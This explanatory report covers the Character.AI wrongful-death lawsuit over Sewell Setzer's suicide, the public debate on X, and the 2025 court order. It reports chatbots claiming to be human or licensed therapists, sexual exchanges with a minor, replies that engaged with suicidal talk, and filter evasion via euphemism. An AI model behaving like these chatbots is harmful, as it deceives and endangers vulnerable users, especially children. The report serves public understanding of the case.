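# The October 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI and the debate on X about chatbot harms

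## The death of Sewell Setzer and the lawsuit of October 2024

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a lawsuit over the death by suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who had spent ten months talking to chatbots on the role-play app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, filed it in a Florida federal court in October 2024. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app (usually called Character.AI as well), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google and its parent company Alphabet. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) describes the case as the first in a US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death. The parties settled in January 2026 without a trial. Public knowledge of the case comes from the complaint Garcia filed to open it, the chat logs and journal she recovered after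 her son's death, and reporters who interviewed her and saw some of that material.

### How Character.AI worked

Character.AI offered companion chatbots, which are built mainly for ongoing personal or role-play conversation, often with a named character, rather than for tasks. Users could create their own characters. According to Garcia's lawyers in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), a user entered a name, a tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a greeting, and could add a longer "definition", often sample dialogue. The company's large language model, a program that generates text by predicting likely next words, then generated all of the character's lines after the greeting. A character's creator could not see other people's conversations with it.

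That division of labour mattered legally because Section 230, the US law that protects online services from most liability for content supplied by others, would protect the company much less if its own model wrote the words. Garcia's lawyers therefore tested how closely the model followed a user's instructions. In June 2024 a tester opened an account as a 13-year-old and created a character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone or be sexual. Within a few exchanges the model had written a kiss into the scene.

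The chatbot in the case played Daenerys Targaryen, from the television series *Game of Thrones*. The company told Roose (2024) that a user had created it without permission from the rights holders. Roose's newspaper column, *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, broke much of the story. More than 20 million people used the service at that time, for over an hour a day on average. The terms of service set a minimum age of 13 in the United States and 16 in Europe. The company's head of trust and safety would not tell Roose how many users were under 18. The app then had no parental controls and no safety features specific to minors. Garcia alleged that Apple's store rated the app 12+ until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+.

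A line on the chat screen reminded users that everything the characters said was made up, but the rest of the design made the characters seem like real people. Three dots appeared while the model prepared a reply, as they do when a person is typing, and some characters denied being chatbots. When one of Garcia's testers, again posing as a 13-year-old, asked a character called "Mental Health Helper" whether it was a real doctor, it replied that it was a real person and not a bot.

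### The founders and Google

Shazeer had joined Google in 2000 and in 2017 co-invented the transformer, the design beneath today's language models. De Freitas wanted to build a chatbot that could talk like a person. Together they led work on Meena, a chatbot that Google announced in February 2020 and then held back for safety review. Former employees who had worked on Meena told Barron that suicide was one of the hardest subjects in that review. The engineers could get the model to respond properly when a user talked openly about suicide, but people in distress often talk indirectly, and the team found euphemism and metaphor much harder to handle.

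Google lowered the project's priority in 2021, and the two men left that November to found Character.AI. Several colleagues went with them, including Romal Thoppilan, who had headed safety for Meena and written a memo on how the model should handle suicidal users. They released a test version in September 2022. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invested in March 2023 as part of a $150 million round that valued the start-up at $1 billion. In a conference interview that Roose quoted, Shazeer said the technology was ready "right now, not in five years, when we solve all the problems".

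The founders returned to Google in August 2024, five months after Setzer's death and before the suit. Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024) reported that the deal gave Google a non-exclusive licence to the start-up's language model. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Co-Founders Hired by Google in Licensing Deal* (2024) added that some of the research team would also move, that the deal would buy out existing investors, and that the start-up's general counsel, Dominic Perella, would temporarily run the company. Later reports put the price at $2.7 billion, and Barron's reported that Shazeer made about $750 million of that.

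### From April 2023 to the filing

Garcia believes that her son first used the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after he turned 14. According to the complaint, by May or June he had become withdrawn and was spending more time alone in his room. He also gave up basketball. On 31 August his school gave him his first demerit, for falling asleep in class. Barron found a very long Character.AI session from the day before. Late in the year Setzer began paying for the $9.99 monthly subscription with a card his parents had given him for snacks.

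His parents noticed the change in him but did not know about Character.AI. They checked his phone and found only ordinary social media. In November and December he went to five sessions with a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and advised less time on social media. The therapist did not know about Character.AI either. On 23 February 2024, after he talked back to a teacher, his parents took away his phone and told him he would not get it back until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about "Dany". On 28 February he found the phone, exchanged a few last messages with the Daenerys chatbot, and died that evening.

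Garcia learned of the app from the police. She spent about two months recovering what she could of the chats, then found a law firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center in Seattle. Its founder, Matthew Bergman, is a former asbestos lawyer who had already sued Meta, TikTok and Snap over harm to young users. Bergman brought in the Tech Justice Law Project, directed by Meetali Jain. The non-profit Center for Humane Technology advised on technical matters.

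Sources differ by a day on the filing date. The court's stamp on the complaint (case 6:24-cv-01903) gives 22 October 2024, as does Law360's docket listing, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2024). The signature page is dated 23 October, and the Tech Justice Law Project's press release gives the filing day as "Wednesday", which was the 23rd. The docket date, 22 October, is the better one to use.

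### The chat evidence

The chat logs give a mixed picture. In September 2023, Setzer told a therapist character that he was thinking of ending his life. The character asked him not to, mentioned the happy times he would miss, and suggested that he talk to family or friends or call a suicide hotline. He answered, "You really don't understand." The Daenerys chatbot also discouraged him when he spoke plainly, replying in one case, "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me."

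Garcia's lawyers also alleged that after Setzer had expressed suicidal thoughts, the Daenerys chatbot kept bringing the subject up and asked whether he had a plan. Crisis counsellors ask that question too, but they do so to get the person help. According to the complaint, when Setzer voiced a doubt about what he was considering, the chatbot replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes the screenshots with "Don't talk that way" before that sentence and "a good reason" in place of "a reason". With those opening words, the reply looks more like a garbled attempt to dissuade him than like encouragement. But a 14-year-old in his state might not have read it that way, and a safe product would not have generated it.

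The evidence is stronger for the allegation of sexual conversations with a minor. The complaint reproduces exchanges with several characters, including one playing a teacher, and Garcia alleged that Setzer had mentioned his age in his chats. Character.AI reviewed the account and told Roose that a user, presumably Setzer, had edited some of the more graphic replies, as the app allowed users to do. But most of the messages showed no sign of editing. Garcia argued that who began such an exchange makes no legal difference, because a child cannot consent.

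In his last messages, Setzer wrote that he would come home to Daenerys, and the chatbot asked him to do so "as soon as possible, my love". He asked what would happen if he came home right now, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king". These messages did not mention death. Within the role-play they could describe a reunion between two characters, and the model had no information about what was happening around the phone. But Setzer had been using "coming home" in this way since late 2023, sometimes close to talk of suicide. Barron noticed that across the logs the chatbot tended to dissuade him when he used explicit words such as "suicide" but encouraged him when he talked of getting to her. One would expect this from a system that predicts text from the wording it receives. The Meena team at Google had struggled with nearly the same weakness, which makes the ambiguity less helpful to the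 defendants than it first appears.

### Garcia's theory of the cause

In the complaint, Garcia's lawyers argued that the harm began with Character.AI's decision to make its chatbots seem human. The chatbots had first-person speech, hesitations like "um", realistic voices and typing dots because people spend longer with something that feels like a person and so supply more training data. The lawyers argued that adolescents are more easily drawn in. By their account, Setzer became dependent, lost sleep, did worse at school, grew depressed and eventually no longer wanted to live outside the app. Garcia (2025) made the same case in testimony to the US Senate, adding that chatbots which constantly mirror and validate a child's emotions deepen the attachment.

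The dependency is the best-documented link. Setzer wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character, and when his parents took his phone, he tried to reach the app on his mother's Kindle and her work computer. The step from dependency to death is harder to prove. As Roose pointed out, adolescent mental health problems rarely have a single cause, and a decline that follows the first use of an app may have other sources. The lawyers relied on the therapist's view that some kind of addiction was behind his condition, but the therapist had been talking about social media. According to the complaint, Setzer could not understand that Daenerys was not real, whereas Roose wrote that he knew this perfectly well and became attached anyway. If Roose was right, the claims about deception are weaker, but the dependency theory can still hold because attachment does not require a false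 belief. Garcia later moved away from the language of addiction. She told Barron that by taking the phone, she had unknowingly cut her son off from someone he then grieved for.

Her reasons for suing the founders and Google went back to Meena. She alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had learned of the dangers at Google and had left because its safety rules stood in their way. According to her complaint, Google had judged the technology too risky to release under its own name, then supported the start-up with money, staff and computing power, and later hired the people back and licensed the model. She therefore called Google a co-creator of the product. She pleaded much of this "on information and belief", meaning that she believed it but could not yet document it.

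### The legal claims

The complaint had eleven counts. Two rested on strict product liability, which makes a maker responsible for harm from a defective product even if the maker was not careless. The defective design claim, against Character.AI and Google, required Garcia to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the death. She listed safer alternatives, including restricting the app to adults, adding parental controls and removing the human-like features. The failure-to-warn claim, against every defendant, required her to show that the defendants knew of a danger that users and parents could not see and did not warn them. She said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the danger.

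Both counts required the app to be a "product". In *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, said this would be difficult to establish, because courts have historically kept the term for tangible things and are reluctant to blame a film or a video game for self-harm. Garcia's lawyers anticipated the objection. They argued that the app came in uniform copies from a store, like other mass-market goods, and quoted Shazeer calling Character.AI "a product first company".

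Negligence is failure to take reasonable care, where that failure causes harm. Garcia brought two negligence counts, again over design and warnings, against Character.AI alone. These counts concern not only the app but also what the company knew about the risk to young users and what a careful company would have done about it. Under a further count, negligence per se, a plaintiff need not argue over what reasonable care required if the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. Garcia cited Florida's statute against computer pornography and child exploitation, so this count depended on a court applying rules about the solicitation of minors to text from a language model.

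Intentional infliction of emotional distress has a high threshold. It requires outrageous conduct, committed deliberately or recklessly, that causes severe distress. Garcia alleged that all the defendants had targeted children with a technology they knew to be dangerous and had collected the children's data to train it.

The wrongful death and survivor claims allowed Megan Garcia to seek damages for her son's estate, but both required her to prove that one of the other alleged wrongs had caused his death. A separate claim sought damages for her own loss of his companionship.

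Two claims concerned business practices. The first, under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, requires a plaintiff to show a practice that would probably mislead a reasonable consumer, or one that is unfair and causes substantial injury. Garcia cited characters that insisted they were human and others that posed as therapists; one that Setzer had interacted with claimed to be licensed and had logged 27.4 million chats by August 2024. Calo thought this claim and the one for emotional distress were legally plausible, and he doubted that Section 230 would protect the company. The second claim, unjust enrichment, requires that a defendant knowingly kept a benefit that it would be unfair to keep without paying. The benefits were Setzer's subscription fees and his conversations, which Garcia said the company had used for training. Besides money, she asked the court to order filters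 for self-harm content, limits on the use of minors' data, and "algorithmic disgorgement", meaning the deletion of models built on data that a company had no right to use.

### The first replies

Character.AI did not answer the allegations about the chats in detail. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, told Roose in a statement that the death was "a tragic situation" and that the company's rules prohibited promoting or depicting self-harm and suicide. The company also posted condolences on X and announced safety changes for minors. Axios' *Florida mom sues Character.AI over her teen son's death* quoted a spokesperson who pointed to measures from the previous six months, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain terms. The pop-up was not active when Setzer died in February, and in October Roose could still hold conversations about depression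 and self-harm without triggering it.

Google spokesperson José Castañeda told Axios that Google had not been involved in developing Character.AI, and the start-up's spokesperson said the two companies had no ongoing relationship. Google said in another statement that the August licence covered the underlying models, not the chatbots or user data, and that it had put none of the technology into its own products. These denials dealt with the period after the founders had left Google, but Garcia's case against the company began with what its managers and engineers had learned from Meena before then.

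## What people on X argued after the filing

The first posts on X came from people who had not yet heard of the lawsuit. On the evening of 22 October 2024, the day of the filing, Character.AI users searched for the site's Targaryen characters and found none. One posted screenshots of the empty results, and the post received more than 410 likes and 30 reposts within a day, according to *Character.AI Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Know Your Meme.

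Roose's column appeared the next morning, and a few hours later Character.AI wrote on X that it was "heartbroken by the tragic loss of one of our users". Within hours, the post had over 1,100 likes and 970 reposts. People don't usually repost a condolence message almost as often as they like it, so many were probably sharing it to criticise it. One user replied that the product had convinced a teenager to die by suicide and that the company had accepted this, though the company had admitted nothing. The reply got about 20 likes and five reposts.

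Much of the debate survives only in posts that websites, newsletters or archives copied. These copies show which arguments people made, but not how common each one was.

### The safety changes and the users who objected

The condolence post linked to a list of safety measures, none of which involved checking users' ages. According to VentureBeat's *Character AI clamps down following teen user suicide, but users are revolting* (2024), the company promised to change its models for under-18s to reduce their exposure to sensitive or suggestive content. It also promised to get better at detecting messages that broke its rules, revise the disclaimer on every chat, and notify users who had spent an hour in one session. The company confirmed removing a group of characters for rule violations and said users would lose their chat histories with them.

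The removals angered people uninvolved in the case. Most of the recorded complaints were on Reddit and Discord, but Ashutosh Shrivastava, who covers AI news on X, posted screenshots of some there. One user wrote that the characters now felt "soulless" and that the site had never really been for children. A paying subscriber had lost months of conversations, including some with characters they had made, and insisted that none of it was inappropriate.

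Some users proposed a separate, more restricted product for under-18s, which would leave the main app freer for adults. Garcia's lawyers had listed restricting the app to adults as one of the safer designs, so this proposal was closer to her position than the tone of users' complaints suggests. Both ideas depend on knowing which users are children, and VentureBeat could not establish how the company enforced its existing minimum age.

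The new measures also left many problems unaddressed. About a week after the announcement, Dupré reported in *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots*, an investigation for the technology site Futurism, that some characters invited users to role-play suicidal thoughts. One had 1.5 million chats. In 16 initial conversations with characters that offered mental health support, the hotline pop-up appeared three times, and only in response to two exact phrasings. A euphemism got a different character past the content filter, even after the tester claimed to be 15. The Meena team at Google had worried about the same weakness years earlier. After Futurism contacted the company, more phrases began to trigger the pop-up, but the characters remained available.

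According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026), Garcia discovered that Character.AI now had chatbots of her dead son and phoned her lawyer, Meetali Jain, to tell her.

### What commentators blamed

The writer Jack Raines blamed the whole idea of AI companions. He thought it had always been "crazy" to expect them to reduce anxiety and help children, because replacing human contact with a screen makes existing problems worse. His post was one of several that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that week in *AI #87*, an issue of his newsletter.

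Setzer's behaviour fits this fairly well. On a family beach trip in September 2023, he would not leave the hotel room, and his mother sent him a picture of his brothers swimming to tempt him out. Barron found that he was deep in conversation with Daenerys at the time. But the complaint also quotes a journal entry in which he was grateful for "not being lonely". He may well have felt less lonely while seeing less and less of other people, and a survey question about loneliness would not detect that withdrawal.

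Martin Casado, a partner at Character.AI investor Andreessen Horowitz, gave the opposite picture in remarks that came out the same day as news of the suit. He said his daughter, also 14, spent a lot of time on the app and brought her characters along when she talked to her friends. Mishra (2024), in *They're not allowed to use that s**t*, set the two stories side by side. Casado's remarks are one investor's account of one child, and Axios noted at the time that there was little evidence for the industry's claim to cure loneliness.

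PoliMath, a pseudonymous commentator, argued that giving AI away so that people become addicted was "extremely bad", and that a paywall would at least keep children out and make everyone else more careful. Setzer's case doesn't fit this proposal well, because he had $20 a month on a debit card and spent half of it on a subscription. His parents never looked at the statements because the amounts were so small. A charge on the first day might have put him off, but any 14-year-old with a card could pay it. PoliMath's worry about the business model is better supported. An Andreessen Horowitz partner had boasted in 2023 that users spent two hours a day on the platform, and Barron found its Reddit forum full of stories about eight-hour sessions and missed exams.

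The AI news account Chubby pointed to Setzer's depression, his access to a gun, and how little psychological help he got once things went wrong. Zvi agreed that much of the blame lay there. The journalist Max Read agreed in part, admitting in his newsletter that his first thought had been about the gun and adding that US law makes it very hard to sue gun manufacturers. Garcia's lawyers, however, alleged that Setzer's depression began only after he found the app. There is less to dispute about the gun than the posts implied, because access to a weapon and months of harmful conversations can both contribute to the same death.

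Read also asked whether it mattered that the app was AI, since a withdrawn boy might have spent the same hours on X, Discord or YouTube and been no healthier. But he hesitated to dismiss the difference because some people seem unusually prone to obsession with chatbots in particular. Users of Replika, an older companion app, had described becoming depressed when their chatbots' personalities changed. Read favoured the political scientist Kevin Munger's suggestion to ban language models from using first-person pronouns.

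Turkle and Pataranutaporn, who study how people relate to machines, raised a similar concern in *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*. They argued that a chatbot only performs emotion and that it is dangerous to presume it can care. But Setzer, by Roose's account, knew that Daenerys was not real, so stilted grammar might have made the character less absorbing but would have had no false belief to correct.

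Child-safety advocates mostly wanted rules. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media (2024), a non-profit that reviews media for families, said companion chatbots without guardrails can do severe harm. Encode (2024), a youth-led campaign group, demanded stronger safety measures on platforms that target young users emotionally. In *New Lawsuit Against Character.AI Shows AI's Child Harms* (2024), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies on AI policy, urged lawmakers not to delay as they had with social media. Tristan Harris interviewed Jain for the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?* (2024), released on 7 November, which presented the suit as a way to change the whole industry. These groups published their statements on their own sites, where the statements are better preserved than anything ordinary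 users wrote on X.

### Corrections in Community Notes

Some of the sharpest disagreements about the facts took place in Community Notes, where X users write and rate corrections that can appear under posts. The Birdwatch Archive (2024), named after the system's original name, preserves several notes about Setzer, but not the posts they corrected or any record of whether X ever displayed the notes.

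Two of the notes contradict each other, though both cite Roose's column. According to one, an AI character talked a 14-year-old into suicide. According to the other, the chatbot never directly led him to it, and the real complaint was the platform's failure to intervene. Each note received at least one helpful rating. The second is closer to the column, although it omits the allegations about sexual content and addictive design.

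A third note, from the early hours of 24 October UTC, argued that nothing in the conversation would have indicated to the AI that "come home" meant suicide, and quoted the chatbot's attempts to dissuade him. That was a fair reading of the passages Roose had published, but it looks too generous given the logs Barron described a year later. In those logs, the chatbot encouraged talk of coming home from late 2023 onwards, which the note's writer could not have known.

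Other notes concerned the parents. One answered a post on 23 October by pointing out that the parents had noticed their son's withdrawal and falling grades and had found him a therapist, adding, "It just didn't work." The note drew nearly 40 ratings in under four hours. The same anonymous writer repeated the point under another post the next day, while granting that the boy's access to a gun was serious. On 25 October someone else added the gun as missing context.

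According to a less sympathetic note, the parents had arranged therapy because of bullying but had "seemingly" ignored other protective measures. The note was wrong about the bullying, since Roose had given trouble at school as the reason for the therapy. It was also unfair about the other measures. Setzer's parents limited his screen time, knew his passcode, searched his phone and eventually took it away. They were looking for the dangers they had heard of. The legal blog Simple Justice's *Tuesday Talk* (2024) still asked whether his parents or the company had the duty to save him, and suggested that his parents would have seen the obsession if they had paid closer attention. They had noticed an obsession but thought it was with social media.

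These corrections did not settle the matter, even among professionals. In March 2026, *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship*, published in Psychiatric Times, stated as fact that the boy died after his chatbot encouraged him to act on his suicidal impulses. Four months later, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism wrote that the character had never de-escalated the situation, which the chat logs contradict.

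### How the complaint changed Mowshowitz's view

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the most careful surviving analysis from that week, and he revised it as he went. He started with the last exchange as the press had reported it. He thought the chatbot had clearly tried to talk Setzer out of suicide earlier, then misunderstood a metaphor at the end. "I can't fault the bot for that," he wrote, because he considered it an easy mistake that Setzer had to some extent engineered.

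Then he read the complaint, which at first made him less sympathetic. He found it long, badly written and full of "obvious nonsense", such as the suggestion that the company was a scheme to harvest children's data so that Google could hire the founders. He also rejected the claim that even sophisticated children could hardly tell these characters from people, because the screen showed a disclaimer. He took the chat evidence more seriously and divided it into three issues.

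He thought the company could respond better to suicidal talk but did not deserve much blame. He wanted the response he would want from a friend, who would try to talk you out of it, point you to help, and not report you unless the danger looked imminent. He feared that companies would shut such conversations down to protect themselves, which would make people less safe. But the complaint showed the chatbot returning to the subject, asking about a plan, and at least "sort of" telling Setzer that fear of pain was not a good reason to hold back.

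That last item is weaker than he realised. Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic*, a later commentary on the case, quotes more of the same reply, in which the character sobs and says, "You can't do that! Don't even consider that!" Even so, the article suggests that a lawyer might build a negligence claim on the app's failure to warn anyone. Mowshowitz wanted to avoid such reporting. Without any reporting, a child in Setzer's position is left on his own, but reporting every dramatic scene would overwhelm emergency services with false alarms, since many users role-play crises they are not having.

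Mowshowitz found the complaint most persuasive on the second issue, sexual content. He said that there was "a lot" of it, that Setzer had not been trying to get around any filter, and that Setzer's persona in at least one chat was explicitly underage. He was less impressed by the test conversations the plaintiff's legal team had staged. He could see how one of them had drifted towards sex, and he argued that with millions of users and endless characters, anyone who looks for outliers will find them. He still called the results unacceptable. He was not otherwise very worried about the sexual material, because a 14-year-old can find far more explicit things online.

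This left what he called "sheer addiction", meaning the hours of use every day, the lost sleep and the fights over access. He wanted to know what kept children coming back, and doubted that it was the erotica. He eventually concluded that the first reports had focused on the wrong things, and that "a lot did indeed go very wrong". He never withdrew his verdict on the final messages, but he stopped treating them as the main question. That also seems right to methodical readers of the logs, given where the evidence is strongest.

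### The comparison with older panics

Zvi asked how this differed from the panics over the game *World of Warcraft* or the singer Marilyn Manson, which "also went wrong sometimes, in remarkably similar ways". Parents in earlier decades had sued Ozzy Osbourne over a song and the makers of *Dungeons & Dragons* over the game. Barron recounts that they lost, partly on free-speech grounds and partly because it is hard to show that words and images caused a death. Freethink also cites a 2021 suit over the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why*, and says that researchers later found that watching the show did not predict youth suicide.

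The record is a good reason to be cautious about accepting the first explanation available. It is a weaker guide to chatbots, because Osbourne's song was the same for every listener, while Setzer's chatbot companion answered him by name, at any hour, and adapted to whatever he had just typed. Shazeer had once dismissed the difference in an interview that Dupré quotes, asking what standard people hold a comic book to. Freethink concedes that interactivity makes these exchanges seem more sinister, but treats this mainly as something that feeds a panic. Interactivity could equally be a reason to expect chatbots to affect children differently, which only research on the children themselves could establish.

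### What research can say about one death

Research on chatbot harms is limited. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in July 2026 that chatbot addiction was especially common among boys and men, with little research to explain why. Freethink complained that California's law on companion chatbots, which Setzer's case inspired, relied on two studies that had not been peer-reviewed.

Much of the work that people cite examines the product rather than its users. The advocacy group ParentsTogether Action had researchers talk to Character.AI's chatbots through child accounts, with support from the paediatrician Jenny Radesky. They counted each reply with harmful content as one instance and sorted the results into five categories, including grooming, emotional manipulation and self-harm. They concluded that the app was unsafe for under-18s. Such a count indicates what a child might encounter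 on the app but doesn't measure what happens to the child afterwards. Bakir and McStay (2025), in *Move fast and break people?*, used the app's design and Garcia's lawsuit to identify risks such as detachment from reality and confusion over emulated empathy. Their ethical analysis does not estimate how many users come to harm.

Advocates have sometimes written as though the question were settled. Torney (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Common Sense Media, said that children were using companion chatbots at massive scale, with "real harm already documented". The footnote to that sentence cites press reports of lawsuits and deaths, including Roose's column. Those reports are grounds for an investigation, but they are not independent confirmation of what the lawsuits allege.

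Better studies would still have trouble separating cause from effect. If lonely teenagers turn to chatbots, a survey will show loneliness among heavy users whether or not the chatbots made it worse. Following the same teenagers over time would help, as would the clinically validated measures that Freethink asks for. But suicide is rare enough that even a large study might include very few deaths. Any result would also be an average, which could hide disastrous effects on a few teenagers if companion chatbots did most of them no harm, or some good.

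Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* goes further and objects to naming any single cause. It cites a review in which about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the week or month before. Igor Galynker, a psychiatrist with nearly 40 years of practice, lost three patients who had never told him they meant to harm themselves. The article questions how the lawsuit can claim with such certainty that a chatbot caused a death when specialists cannot foresee suicide in their own patients.

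This argument is persuasive against headlines that say an AI killed a child, but less persuasive as a defence of Character.AI. Even when nobody could have predicted a death, it may still be possible to say afterwards that something made it more likely, and Techdirt acknowledges that some conversations could make a crisis worse. Unlike Galynker's patients, Setzer did disclose what he was thinking, several times and in plain words, to chatbots. Kelly Green, who researches suicide prevention at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dupré that people feel suicidal partly because they feel disconnected from other people, and that she did not know that a machine would solve that.

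## Who could be held liable: the court case, the settlement and what followed

Before a jury could decide whether a chatbot had caused Setzer's death, Garcia had to defeat the argument that the law gave her no claim, however bad the chats were.

### Section 230

American internet companies usually cite Section 230 as a defence when they are sued over harmful content. If a user of X libels a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not X. The statute does not protect a company from liability for content it is even partly responsible for creating, so Character.AI would have had trouble claiming protection for replies that its own model generated.

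The company could still have argued that users supplied the characters. A user had created the Daenerys character, Setzer steered the scenes with his own messages, and someone, presumably Setzer, had rewritten some of the more graphic replies. This argument is strong for the rewritten replies but weak for the others, because an instruction to play a fictional queen does not specify how she should answer a boy who talks about suicide.

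No one tested a Section 230 defense in Garcia's case. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reported that no defendant in the chatbot suits had invoked Section 230 by mid-October 2025.

### The First Amendment defence

Character.AI relied on the First Amendment instead. Garcia amended her complaint in November 2024, and the company moved to dismiss it on 24 January 2025, arguing that its chatbots' output was speech and that users had a right to receive it. A defendant can raise free speech even in a private lawsuit because an award of damages is an act of the state.

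The defendants stressed the listener's rights, a choice the law professor Eric Goldman found interesting in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. It let them avoid saying whether they were the publishers, an admission that could hurt them in a defamation case. But it also meant defending a listener's right to receive something to which he had allegedly become addicted. Goldman thought most of Garcia's case was wrong, but admitted that this made him very uncomfortable.

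The defence had good precedents. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children because games, like books, communicate ideas. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bloomberg Government that using a chatbot is much like playing a game. She said that if chatbot output had no free-speech protection, a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution said that most great literature manipulates the emotions. He argued that *Romeo and Juliet* makes teenage suicide romantic, and said he did not want a jury deciding whether that was reasonable.

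Garcia replied in March 2025 that predictive text from a chatbot is not speech, and that even if it were, the First Amendment would not protect output as harmful as this, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). Her lawyer Matthew Bergman later defended the first argument by calling the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" with no person's thoughts behind it.

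The second argument is safer, because Branum's fear about censorship is hard to answer if Bergman is right that output is never speech. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, pointed out that a court can call something speech and still find it unprotected, as with incitement, threats and sexual exploitation. A court that reasoned this way could allow a claim over sexual messages to a child without giving the government control of everything a chatbot writes. That reasoning would help Garcia less with the messages about suicide, whose wording was more ambiguous.

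### The order of 21 May 2025

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida heard the parties on 28 April 2025. The court's *Order* (2025), which she signed on 20 May and which was docketed the next day, let most of the case proceed. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a plausible claim. Conway therefore did not find that the app was defective, that Google knew of a danger or that a chatbot contributed to the death. No witness had testified, and the defendants had not yet had a chance to present their evidence.

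Conway allowed Character.AI to raise its users' speech rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller argue on behalf of young male customers. She then asked whether the chatbot's output was speech at all. The defendants had compared it to video games and social media, but she wanted to know how it was similar, and thought they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech.

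Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social media moderation. Barrett reasoned that if a company writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out a human decision about what to express. If the company instead tells a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that any human has made that decision. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. She was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage", so the company could make the argument again later with more evidence.

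Goldman called this plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech and Barrett was speculating in a non-binding opinion. He thought the right question was who the speaker was. That is closer to Barrett's question than his tone suggests, because she was also looking for a human behind the words. The bigger problem is that Conway accepted that listeners have rights but didn't explain why those rights should depend on whether a human chose the words.

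Free-speech groups wanted an appeals court to take up the question immediately. A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss must normally wait until the case is over to appeal, but a judge can certify an important legal question for immediate appeal. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) urged Conway to certify the question and argued that constitutional protection does not weaken because people use a new technology to produce their words. The *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) from CDT and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) supported the same request. In *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, the Center for Humane Technology and Garcia's lawyer Meetali Jain applauded Conway for a "thoughtful and nuanced opinion".

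### An age check and a sentence

Garcia's strict liability claims still depended on the app being a product, and courts have generally refused to count words, images and ideas as products. But in 2022 a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product after a driver allegedly distracted by it hit someone. That claim concerned how the app worked, not any idea in it. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

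The missing age check passes the test, because the company's choice to let people in without confirming their age would be the same whatever the characters went on to write. Conway listed it among the design allegations, along with the lack of reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Garcia would still have had to prove that the missing check caused the death, and she had a problem there that Conway did not need to address in her order. Setzer was 14, and the terms of service admitted 13-year-olds, so a check that merely enforced the company's own rule would have let him in. It could have protected him only in combination with another change, such as an adults-only app or a restricted version for teenagers.

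A claim that the disputed reply, "That's not a reason not to go through with it", was itself a defective product would fail, because the words are an expression within the app, like a line in a game book. Garcia could still use the reply as evidence of a design fault, for instance that nothing reliably interrupted the role-play when a user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Conway left room for this argument when she wrote that the conversations may ultimately have harmed Setzer, but that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

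Goldman thinks the whole division is illusory. He argues that nobody can describe what is wrong with an app without describing what it displays, and that design choices are a form of expression. This argument works well against the complaint about mannerisms, since an "um" is both a design feature and a word on the screen, but poorly against the complaint about the age check, which one can describe without quoting any chat. He also argued that the First Amendment forbids governments to require age checks online, so lacking one cannot be a defect. A month after the order, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic sites. The ruling did not concern chatbots, but it established that the First Amendment does not forbid all such requirements.

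John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, objects to strict liability for AI altogether. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, he argues that courts notice the injury but miss the benefits spread across everyone else, so liability may discourage systems that do more good than harm. This is a serious worry if every bad sentence from a general-purpose model can lead to a lawsuit, but it is a weaker argument against requiring age checks, which would leave adults with nearly everything they had before.

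### The claims that survived

Only one of Garcia's claims failed outright, the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Florida, this claim usually requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct must target the person suing or happen in front of her. Setzer's conversations took place on his devices, and his mother did not know about them.

Conway let the negligence claim proceed under a broad Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. As she read the complaint, releasing the app had created such a risk. She did not rely on the argument by Garcia's lawyers that the company's control over the app gave it a special duty towards Setzer, like a hospital's duty to a patient in its custody, for which they had cited no authority.

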